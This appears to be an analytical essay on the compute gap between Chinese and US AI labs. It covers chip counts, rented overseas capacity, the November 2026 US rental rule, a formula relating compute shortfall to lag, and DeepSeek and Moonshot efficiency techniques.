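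The serving comparison is also approximate. OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025, or about 870,000 H100-equivalents at its year-end level, while Corvino's minimum for all of China is 431,000. A country can have enough chips to serve its users and still have too few for training, which needs the best ones, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells.

Luong's *Two Loops* compares training runs, giving 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. This roughly 33-fold difference may reflect the two companies' choices more than their resources. xAI had the smallest fleet of Epoch's five American developers, but its run was far larger than Alibaba's because it put so much of that fleet's time into one model.

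Training Qwen3-Max did not require a large share of China's chips. In a well-run training job, an H100 sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 10,000 of them could do 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in about six weeks. China had the equivalent of many such clusters. Alibaba may have preferred to train several models or to keep its chips for cloud customers. The ratio also excludes compute used for experiments.

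The most useful number for explaining the lag is the ratio between two labs' R&D compute, since R&D compute covers both experiments and final training runs. In 2024 and 2025, a frontier lab probably had 20 to 40 times as much of it as an independent Chinese lab.

### Compute rented abroad

Rented capacity is the largest and least certain part of Zakaria's total. Export controls long restricted the sale of chips to China but not their use over the internet, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia or Japan that it could not legally import. In May, Carnegie Endowment (2026) described such deals as lawful and common. In one, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Tom's Hardware reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. If each of these chips counts as 2.5 H100s,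 the two deals total nearly 130,000 H100-equivalents.

Cloud companies do not publish what they rent to Chinese customers, so it is hard to say how many more such deals there are. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates the total at between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The low figure comes from reported deals. To get the high figure, King takes the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022 and subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that do not rent out chips, and the capacity that American frontier labs use. The high figure is therefore an upper limit on what Chinese companies could rent, and King thinks the real amount is probably near the bottom of the range.

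A single site can change these estimates a lot. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that a campus in Johor, Malaysia, has 584,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Zakaria's figure for all rented capacity. Epoch does not know who owns the chips.

The delay in sending data over long distances seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle to Chinese labs using this capacity for large training runs, though Zakaria cites it as a reason to doubt that they can. The chips in a cluster need fast connections to each other, but the engineers directing the run can be thousands of kilometres away. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad may be a greater difficulty.

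### Where the shortage shows

The shortage is easiest to see in what labs can offer their customers. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions in July 2026, within days of announcing Kimi K3, because it lacked the compute to meet demand.

When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, subscribers complained that a few complex tasks used up their allowances. *KIMI之殇* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes one developer's test of two accounts on the 699-yuan plan. At Moonshot's developer prices, the old allowance was worth 1.94 times the new one. Moonshot had meanwhile cut those prices by about a third, from 20 to 13 yuan per million input tokens and from 100 to 68 yuan per million output tokens.

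According to the essay, outsiders cannot tell from such complaints how short of compute the company is. A lab may also tighten allowances to make more money. The July suspension is firmer evidence, since Moonshot was turning away people who wanted to pay. The author also recalls a 2024 dinner at which a Moonshot cofounder declined to supply a group of business customers, citing a lack of compute.

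China's daily token use nearly quadrupled in the six months to June 2026, reaching about 500 trillion. Labs with too few chips can meet some of the demand for their models by publishing the weights, because cloud companies elsewhere can then serve the models on their own chips. But the lab that paid for the research may earn little from that use.

Like Chinese labs, American labs run short of serving capacity. The difference is that Anthropic could rent another company's entire data centre when it needed more. In 2026, it agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, while rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 percent.

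Experiments matter more for catching up, but there is no public record of the ones a lab didn't run. Corvino's figures give a rough idea of the scale. They imply that China as a whole has about 298 million H100-hours a year for training. Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, roughly the share it gave to R&D that year, could supply that many hours in two weeks. Even if the true number for China is five times higher, the same half of the fleet could supply it in ten weeks.

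Chinese labs also prefer to train on Nvidia chips when they can get them. Epoch AI attributes this partly to software. Nvidia's tools are mature, while those for Chinese chips are unstable and poorly documented, so engineers who switch lose development time as well as computing speed.

### How much Huawei can add

Huawei makes China's most powerful AI chips and sells more of these chips than any domestic rival. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is almost as much compute as all the Chinese-made chips in Zakaria's count. Nvidia will ship the equivalent of about 23 million H100s that year. Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of that, or 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch's estimates most favorable to Huawei.

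Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each one does roughly seven times as much arithmetic; together these differences multiply to produce the gap. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. It compares better on memory. If the 950DT version costs about $20,000, as Epoch assumes, that is half the price of Nvidia's B300, and the two chips move data to and from memory equally fast per dollar. Memory speed matters more than arithmetic for some inference work, so counting in H100-equivalents may understate how useful Huawei's chips are for serving users.

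The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that the December 2024 export controls cover. Epoch breaks Huawei's 2026 production down by where the memory comes from:

- 750,000 chips use a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity.
- 430,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.
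- 80,000 use newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory.

Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

The processors themselves are less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Making millions of Ascend processors would take at most 20,000 of them. Epoch expects that later in the decade, memory will become more plentiful and the weaker performance of each chip will become the larger problem.

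Huxiu reports that DeepSeek plans to deploy at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950-series chips. These would provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents of compute, a large addition for an independent Chinese lab but under 5 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. China could also legally import more Nvidia chips. King notes that Washington now considers licences for the H200, reportedly with a limit of 75,000 chips per customer.

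### The November 2026 rule

On November 19, 2026, the US began to restrict compute rentals as well. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip sales (BIS, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The same applies if the owner of chips already abroad later starts using them this way. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of peak speed in the export rules. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold, far fewer than a frontier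 training run needs. A provider cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several linked sites.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Its effect will depend on how many licences the Commerce Department grants and whether the department can find out who uses a data centre. If Chinese companies lost all the rented capacity in Zakaria's estimate, they would lose more than a third of their compute, including many of their most advanced chips.

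People familiar with Moonshot's plans expect a noticeable effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company thinks the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person said that the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later, but that American defences against distillation had already delayed it.

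These forecasts come from unnamed people and concern a rule only a week old, and Moonshot's is for the worst case. Moonshot and Z.ai also have an interest in how severe the restrictions appear. But a longer interval between releases would matter even if each new Moonshot model came out as close to the frontier as before. Because the lag grows every day between releases, lengthening the interval from six months to twelve would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag.

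## Working out how long a lag that shortfall predicts

A simple formula turns a compute shortfall into the lag to expect from a trailing lab that has no special advantage.

### The lag formula

Suppose a model's capability depends on its effective compute, which is the compute that went into it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If the frontier lab's compute grows by a factor c each year and efficiency grows by a factor a, its effective compute grows by a factor of c × a. A trailing lab that uses the same methods with 1/R of the compute also has 1/R of the effective compute. The frontier stood at that level L years ago, when

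(c × a)^L = R

Taking logarithms gives

L = ln R / ln(c × a)

With placeholder values of c = 4 and a = 3, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, so a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute trails by a little less than a year.

| Compute shortfall (R) | Predicted lag |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.3 months |
| 10 | 11.1 months |
| 33 | 16.9 months |

Each doubling of the shortfall adds 3.3 months to the lag, whether from 2 to 4 or from 20 to 40. Export controls that halved a lab's compute would therefore set it back by about three months. The formula can also be used to estimate the shortfall from the lag. A lag of eight months corresponds to a shortfall of about 5.2, and a lag of three months to one of about 1.9.

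The formula rests on four assumptions:

- Compute and efficiency are interchangeable, so that doubling either has the same effect on capability.
- Both have grown at a steady rate over the period of the lag.
- New methods reach the trailing lab at once and help it as much as they help the leader.
- R compares the same kind of compute at both labs, and both divide it similarly between experiments and final training runs.

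The formula measures how long ago the leader was at the trailing lab's current level, so the result doesn't depend on how fast the trailing lab's own compute has grown. The forward-looking lag, which is the time the trailing lab needs to reach today's frontier, uses that lab's growth rate in place of c. With R = 10 and a = 3, this lag is 11.1 months if the lab's compute grows fourfold a year and 15.4 months if it doubles each year.

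### Current estimates of c and a

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about 5× a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November estimate that compute spending is growing 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× at Anthropic. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a figure of about 1.4× a year for growth in the computing a dollar buys, so those spending rates imply that compute is growing at a similar rate, 4.2× to 5.6× a year. Training compute doesn't rise with every new model, however. According to an analysis in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it had concentrated on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and applied it to a smaller model.

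Estimates of a are much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates ranging from 2.8× to 4× a year, one of which is an informal guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5×. But Anson Ho, who co-wrote the study behind the 2.8× estimate, now thinks progress is faster. Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×.

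The interval is wide because labs rarely disclose training compute and few benchmarks stay useful for long. Ho's earlier study also assumed that every lab has equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false and could bias the result in either direction. A direct comparison supports a figure nearer the low end. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a general-knowledge test although both used the same amount of training compute, which works out to an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year.

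The next table uses c = 5 and the 20- to 40-fold shortfall in research and development compute that independent Chinese labs had relative to frontier labs in 2024 and 2025.

| Efficiency growth (a) | Basis | Lag if R = 20 | Lag if R = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | low end of Ho's interval | 15.6 months | 19.2 months |
| 3× | older estimates | 13.3 months | 16.3 months |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 9.2 months | 11.3 months |
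| 50× | high end of Ho's interval | 6.5 months | 8.0 months |

Most careful measurements of the lag fall between three and eight months, so the trailing labs are closer to the frontier than the two middle rows predict. With a = 10, an eight-month lag corresponds to a compute shortfall of about 14-fold, and a three-month lag to about 2.7-fold. If the true shortfall is 30-fold, the trailing labs perform as if they had 2 to 11 times the compute they have. With a = 3, the range is 5 to 15 times.

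Better engineering, learning from rivals and deployment data together have to explain that multiple, which may be small. If efficiency grows 50× a year and the shortfall is 20×, a lab that trails by seven or eight months needs no special explanation. But a three-month lag is too short for any row of the table to explain.

### When the frontier speeds up

Under the formula, a lag can also shrink without the trailing lab catching up in compute or efficiency. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year on its capabilities index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If index points track the logarithm of effective compute, that logarithm is growing 2.3 times as fast. A shortfall that used to put a lab a year behind would now put it about five months behind.

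This requires the new methods to spread quickly, and some of what counts as efficiency may not spread through published papers. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10× a year would imply a millionfold gain between them. Their designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Ho thinks much of it came from better training data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars.

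A delay in learning the leader's methods is easy to add to the formula. If the trailing lab gets each improvement d years late, then

L = (ln R + d × ln a) / ln(c × a)

With c = 5 and a = 10, a six-month delay adds 3.5 months to the lag. For a 30-fold shortfall, the predicted lag rises from 10.4 months to almost 14. If the best data stays inside American labs, the other explanations have more to account for, unless Chinese labs can get an equivalent through distillation.

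### Matching an old result and reaching a new one

Reports that AI is rapidly getting cheaper usually describe the cost of a fixed capability, so they don't necessarily mean that the leaders' advantage is disappearing. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 four years later. They call this the access effect, because it lets more developers reach a given level. The same efficiency improvements also have a performance effect, which lets every developer build something better with the same money.

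The leader benefits from the performance effect too, because it can spend its larger budget on a capability nobody has reached yet. In the lag formula, a constant shortfall gives a constant lag however fast methods improve. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to keep discovering new capabilities first unless performance reaches a ceiling. They also note that leaders have raised their spending faster than others and may keep some methods secret. Both would widen the gap.

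The lag depends on how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates this rate by finding, for each capability level, the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed falls by 16× a year at the median level and by about 60× a year in an average with subjective weights. If c = 5 and the shortfall is 20 to 40, the predicted lag is 8 to 10 months at the 16× rate and 6 to 8 months at the 60× rate.

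The 60× figure would bring the prediction within the measured range, but it would not explain why the labs stay close. Distillation lets a small model reach a given score with little compute of its own, and the estimate leaves out the compute that went into the larger model it learned from. The explanation would also be somewhat circular, because the rate is probably based partly on the trailing labs' low-compute models, whose success is what needs explaining. The study uses Epoch's training-compute data, which is most reliable for open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

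Falling prices for using a model are an even poorer guide. *The Price of Progress* (2025) removes the effect of cheaper hardware from the price of running open-weight models at a fixed level of performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the remaining efficiency gain at 3.22× a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.54× to 6.75×. This is close to the older estimates for training, but it concerns the cost of running a model that has already been developed.

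### Do new methods favour large labs?

The formula applies the same efficiency gain to both labs, but some methods may help more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm that helps as much as doubling compute in a run of 10^15 FLOP, and as much as a thousandfold increase in compute at 10^25.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models using the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They also trained a Transformer without four later improvements. It gained from extra compute at almost the same rate as the modern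 version, so those improvements helped about equally at every size they tried.

The team then extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, at which the move from LSTMs to early Transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352. Combined with other changes, this gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360× since 2012, or about 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of the gain came from the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, two changes whose benefits grew with compute.

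If this pattern holds today, much of what analysts measure as a is really the effect of c. In the extreme case, there are no new methods, and existing ones work better in larger runs. A trailing lab then performs as well as the leader did when the leader had the same amount of compute, so the lag is ln R / ln c years. With R = 30 and c = 5, that is 25 months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an equally severe model, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. A lab whose T is below A gains nothing from better algorithms until it gets more compute.

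A lag of 25 months is an upper limit and probably far too long for today's labs. American and Chinese developers all switched to Transformers years ago, and the later changes tested in the experiments depended little on scale. The largest runs used about 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation to 2023 spans roughly five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out post-training, where much recent progress has occurred. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data played a larger part.

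Past methods may also have favoured scale because researchers expected to have more compute and developed methods to suit, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests. A lab that expects to stay short of chips has reason to look for methods that work well in smaller runs.

### How well compute predicts performance

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested the link between compute and performance in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to explain each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by its training compute, release period and developer. They attributed the variation that these factors didn't explain to the individual model.

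At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. Training compute rose almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model in the sample's first period, and GPT-4.5, the best in its last. Shared methods improved efficiency by only 7.5×, or about 3.5× a year if the gain is spread evenly between the midpoints of those two periods. The paper concludes that developers without access to large amounts of compute are likely to fall behind.

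Mertens and colleagues had to rely on an outside estimate for the compute of GPT-4.5, as they did for other large closed models. The estimate is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times what Epoch lists for Grok 4. Using it may exaggerate how much of the improvement came from scale, but compute remained the main driver of improvement when they removed all the models with such estimates. The study excludes reasoning models, so it covers little of the period in which Chinese labs came closest to the frontier.

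The paper's developer estimates do not suggest that Chinese labs were generally more efficient. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers used as the baseline. Converting the other coefficients in the same way gives about 7 times for Alibaba's Qwen and 10 times for OpenAI, although the OpenAI figure is too imprecise to show a real difference.

Compute predicted performance less well outside the frontier, and it explained 32 percent of the variation across all 809 models. Even within one company, models near the top of the efficiency range turned compute into test scores 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom.

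Among later models, a large gap in compute can come with a small gap in performance. According to Epoch AI, xAI trained Grok 4 with roughly 120 times the compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, though the figure for Grok 4 is speculative. Grok 4 came out four months earlier and scores less than one point higher on Epoch's index.

American labs with plenty of chips provide another check. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.75 times as much compute as Meta's AI lab and 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI. With c = 5 and a = 10, Meta should trail by 1.7 months and SpaceXAI by 3.2. But the models they released in August 2026, Muse Spark 1.2 and Grok 4.6, reached scores that the frontier had passed six months earlier. Measured the same way, Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed by 4.4 months when it came out in July.

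Meta and SpaceXAI were therefore further behind than their compute predicts, while Moonshot was closer. The formula is a reasonable guide to the delay from a compute shortage, but poor execution can add to that delay and good execution can offset some of it. Comparing only the best Chinese lab with the frontier also introduces a selection effect, because it leaves out labs with similar resources that did worse.

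### Do diminishing returns close the gap?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* offers a different reason to expect convergence. Language models get better at predicting text as training compute C grows, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson use the relationship

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Extra compute reduces only the first term. They compare a lab that spends a fixed amount on training with one whose budget grows 3.57× a year, while both benefit from better hardware and methods. With their figures, the difference in loss widens for a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero.

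The lag can grow even as the difference in loss vanishes. Under the same assumptions, the effective compute of the lab with the fixed budget grows 3.9× a year and the leader's grows 14×, so the lag increases by almost six months every year. A lab can be years behind and still look close on a test that barely distinguishes the best models.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) work out which measures of performance behave this way. If a score has a maximum, such as 100 percent on a benchmark, a lab with slower-growing compute eventually catches up. If a measure has no upper limit, the difference disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, which itself grows extremely slowly. The length of task a model can complete grows much faster than that, so the leader can stay ahead on this measure indefinitely.

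The same skill can fall into either group. Under the scaling relationship above, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much compute. A lab with a thirtieth of the leader's compute would have about 1.7 times the error rate, so if the leader's model got 2 percent of a test's questions wrong, the trailing lab's model would get about 3.4 percent wrong. A programmer who checks every short piece of code might hardly notice the difference. One who wants to leave an agent alone for as long as possible would care more, because a single error can spoil a long task.

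Competition may also lead trailing labs to focus on visible gaps. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) gives two conditions for developers to catch up. The weaker lab must still have productive ways to improve, and evaluations must reward it for using them. This fits the small gaps on popular public tests. The conditions are harder to meet for skills that the available investments do little to improve.

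Fogelson and colleagues distinguish between cases where export controls only delay a lab with restricted compute and cases where they preserve a lasting lead. They cause only a delay when a fixed level of ability is enough, because the lab will eventually reach that level as hardware and methods improve. Helping someone reproduce a known software vulnerability may be such a case. If more capability always brings more advantage, controls on chips can preserve a lead for as long as they keep the compute gap open.

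## Checking what efficient engineering recovers

If methods improve 3× to 10× a year, the best Chinese labs perform as if they had 2 to 15 times their actual compute. Efficient engineering is the best-documented explanation, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish detailed technical reports. Their methods save a great deal of compute and memory, but a method shortens the lag only if the leading labs don't use it, or something equally good, on their larger stock of chips.

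### What DeepSeek-V3 cost to train

DeepSeek released V3, the model underlying R1, in December 2024. Its reported training cost of $5.6 million became the most quoted number in the debate over chips. A standard formula gives a rough check:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more per parameter. This count leaves out the work of relating tokens to each other, which is small for short texts.

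According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The run took 2.664 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a little under two months. That works out to about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, or 35 percent of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A well-run job on H100s does slightly better, so V3 needed so few chip-hours mainly because it used few parameters for each token.

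The reported chip-hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from V3's dimensions that training took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours.

DeepSeek used another 119,000 chip-hours to train the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, bringing the total to 2.788 million. It calculated a cost of $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The company said this figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and, because it covers only V3, the extra training that produced R1. V3's post-training used examples from an R1-series model, but the 5,000 hours don't include that model's own training.

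At two other Chinese labs, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs took 12 and 23 percent of R&D compute spending. If DeepSeek's share was similar, developing V3 used $25 million to $45 million worth of compute. That is about four to eight times the famous figure, which covers only the final run, but still far less than OpenAI spent.

### Mixture-of-experts

In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces many of the large layers with sets of smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and picks only a few, which saves arithmetic in both training and serving. A dense model with V3's 671 billion parameters would need 18 times as much training compute on the same data. This figure overstates the saving, because a dense model of that size would be more capable.

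A mixture-of-experts design does not save memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, more than 17 H100s can hold. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running the model on groups of at least 64 chips with fast connections between them.

Routing is also hard to get right. The experts that the router picks most often early on learn faster, so it picks them even more, while others stop learning. Uneven loads waste time too, because the other chips have to wait for the busiest one. After each training step for V3, DeepSeek lowered the scores of overloaded experts by a small fixed amount and raised those of underused ones.

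K3 has 896 experts in nearly every layer and uses 16 of them per token, compared with 8 of 384 in its predecessor, K2. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that with so many experts, fixed adjustments for balancing the load either overshoot or take too long. Moonshot instead calculates, from each batch of tokens, the adjustment that would have balanced the load. It also halves the width of the data the experts receive, which reduces traffic between chips.

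### Attention that stores less

Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. For every token, it computes a key, which is used to compute how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information passed on to them. The model keeps both in a cache that grows with the text, so long texts take a lot of memory and each new token takes more computation. This matters for coding agents, which may read whole repositories, and for reasoning models, which write at length before answering.

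DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, introduced with V2 in 2024, stores one small vector per token in each layer and rebuilds the keys and values from it. In a model with K3's dimensions, an uncompressed cache for a million tokens would take about 4.6 terabytes. Latent attention in every layer would reduce that to 107 gigabytes.

Moonshot went further by using Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of K3's 93 layers. Each of these layers has a set of fixed-size tables instead of a growing cache. For every token, the layer lets old contents fade, removes what it had stored under a similar key, and writes the new information. These tables cannot reliably return an exact word from far back, so the other 24 layers keep latent attention. The cache for a million tokens then takes about 28 gigabytes.

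The saving over latent attention alone cannot exceed 93/24, or about 3.9 times, and below about 2,900 tokens the tables take up more memory than they save. But the tables also seem to improve quality. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another developer's tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Replacing an older kind of table, whose contents all fade at the same rate, with Moonshot's version raised scores by 2 to 6 points in mathematics and by 5 points on MMLU-Pro.

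DeepSeek took a different approach in V4, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Some layers merge every few tokens into one entry and use a scoring step that takes little compute to choose which entries to read. Others merge much larger groups of tokens and read every resulting entry. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. With a million tokens of context, V4 Pro needs 27 percent as much arithmetic per token and 10 percent as much cache as V3.2, an updated V3. The savings are smaller for short texts.

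These techniques mainly help serving, but they also reduce the compute needed for post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that score well. Much of the compute goes into generating those attempts, which is the same work as answering users. A lab that can serve long texts with less compute can therefore do more of this training on the same chips.

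### Fewer bits and better updates

Low-precision arithmetic stores numbers in fewer bits. Sixteen bits used to be standard for training, but DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in 8 bits. Halving the number of bits halves the memory needed and the data a chip has to move, and chips built for the format can also calculate about twice as fast. Using fewer bits also means more rounding, since 8 bits can represent only 256 values and 4 bits only 16. To limit the rounding error, developers give each small block of numbers its own scale.

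V4 and K3 both store their experts' weights in 4 bits. The two labs simulated the rounding during post-training so the models would learn to tolerate it. For now, 4-bit storage mostly saves memory. DeepSeek notes that current chips multiply 4-bit weights no faster than 8-bit ones in the combination it uses, though future chips could be a third more efficient. Labs with access to the newest chips would benefit most from that gain.

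Muon is an optimiser, a rule for turning a model's errors into changes to its parameters, so it saves compute only in training. The usual optimiser, AdamW, sets the size of the change separately for each parameter, while Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters at once. It splits the proposed change into independent directions and makes them all equally strong, so that a few large ones don't dominate. It does this by replacing a change UΣVᵀ with UVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths of the directions. For V4, DeepSeek approximates this with ten rounds of matrix multiplication.

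In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot reported that Muon "substantially outperforms" AdamW at the same model size and compute. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) treats K2 as the proof that Muon, modified with QK-Clip, works for models with a trillion parameters. *Dion3* (2026) attributes part of this success to the training software of the time, which happened to divide models among chips in a way that suited Muon, and to K2's many small experts, which kept most of its matrices small. Later versions of the software dropped that arrangement, so other labs may find Muon less efficient to use.

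### Software for weaker chips

The H800's slow connections to other chips are a problem for mixture-of-experts models, which constantly send tokens between chips. For V3, DeepSeek scheduled the work so that chips calculate while data is in transit. It refined this in V4 by dividing the experts into groups, so that a chip can work on one group while the tokens for the next arrive. In DeepSeek's tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, this made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good software without the technique, and up to 1.96 times as fast for work such as reinforcement learning.

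DeepSeek also calculated that V4 Pro needs one gigabyte per second of connection speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. A chip running at the H800's 16-bit peak of 990 trillion operations per second therefore needs about 160 gigabytes per second, and faster connections bring little benefit.

This helps explain why the first export controls were weak. The chip they allowed was slower mainly in a way that software could hide. Scheduling cannot make up for slow arithmetic in the same way, so it helps much less with the H20, which does arithmetic far more slowly.

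Chinese-made chips need more adaptation. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) found advertisements for engineers who know Nvidia's software and for others who know Huawei's. Their best guess is that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pretraining large models. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

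*China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese processors. In July, Gordon wrote that the model was level with OpenAI and Anthropic models from February. If Meituan's claim is right, Chinese chips can be used to train a model of that size, though they may need more time, power or engineering effort than Nvidia's.

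AI can do some of the adaptation. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of Moonshot's work optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run each operation on a chip. But in Moonshot's own tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 optimised kernels about as well as K3, so American engineers had similar help.

### What changed in 2026

DeepSeek's recent models show how far these methods have advanced since V3.

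| Model | Released | Parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Training FLOP (formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4 Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

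Before post-training, V4 Flash beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks, although its training run used about a quarter less compute than V3's. V4 Pro's training run was larger. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, it would have taken about 8 million H800-hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. It still used only about a fiftieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4.

The September model shows a faster gain. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that, before post-training, the model was comparable to V4 Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding. By the formula, it needed less than half of V4 Pro's training compute, assuming that each training token used all 16 billion active parameters, as tokens do when the model writes. It uses 8 billion when reading, which suits agents because they read far more than they write. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, a quarter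 of V4 Flash's.

Not all of this is engineering in the narrow sense, since DeepSeek gives part of the credit to better training data. It also says V4.1 Flash's post-training used no new algorithms, and the changes were in the automatically generated tasks and the amount of practice on them.

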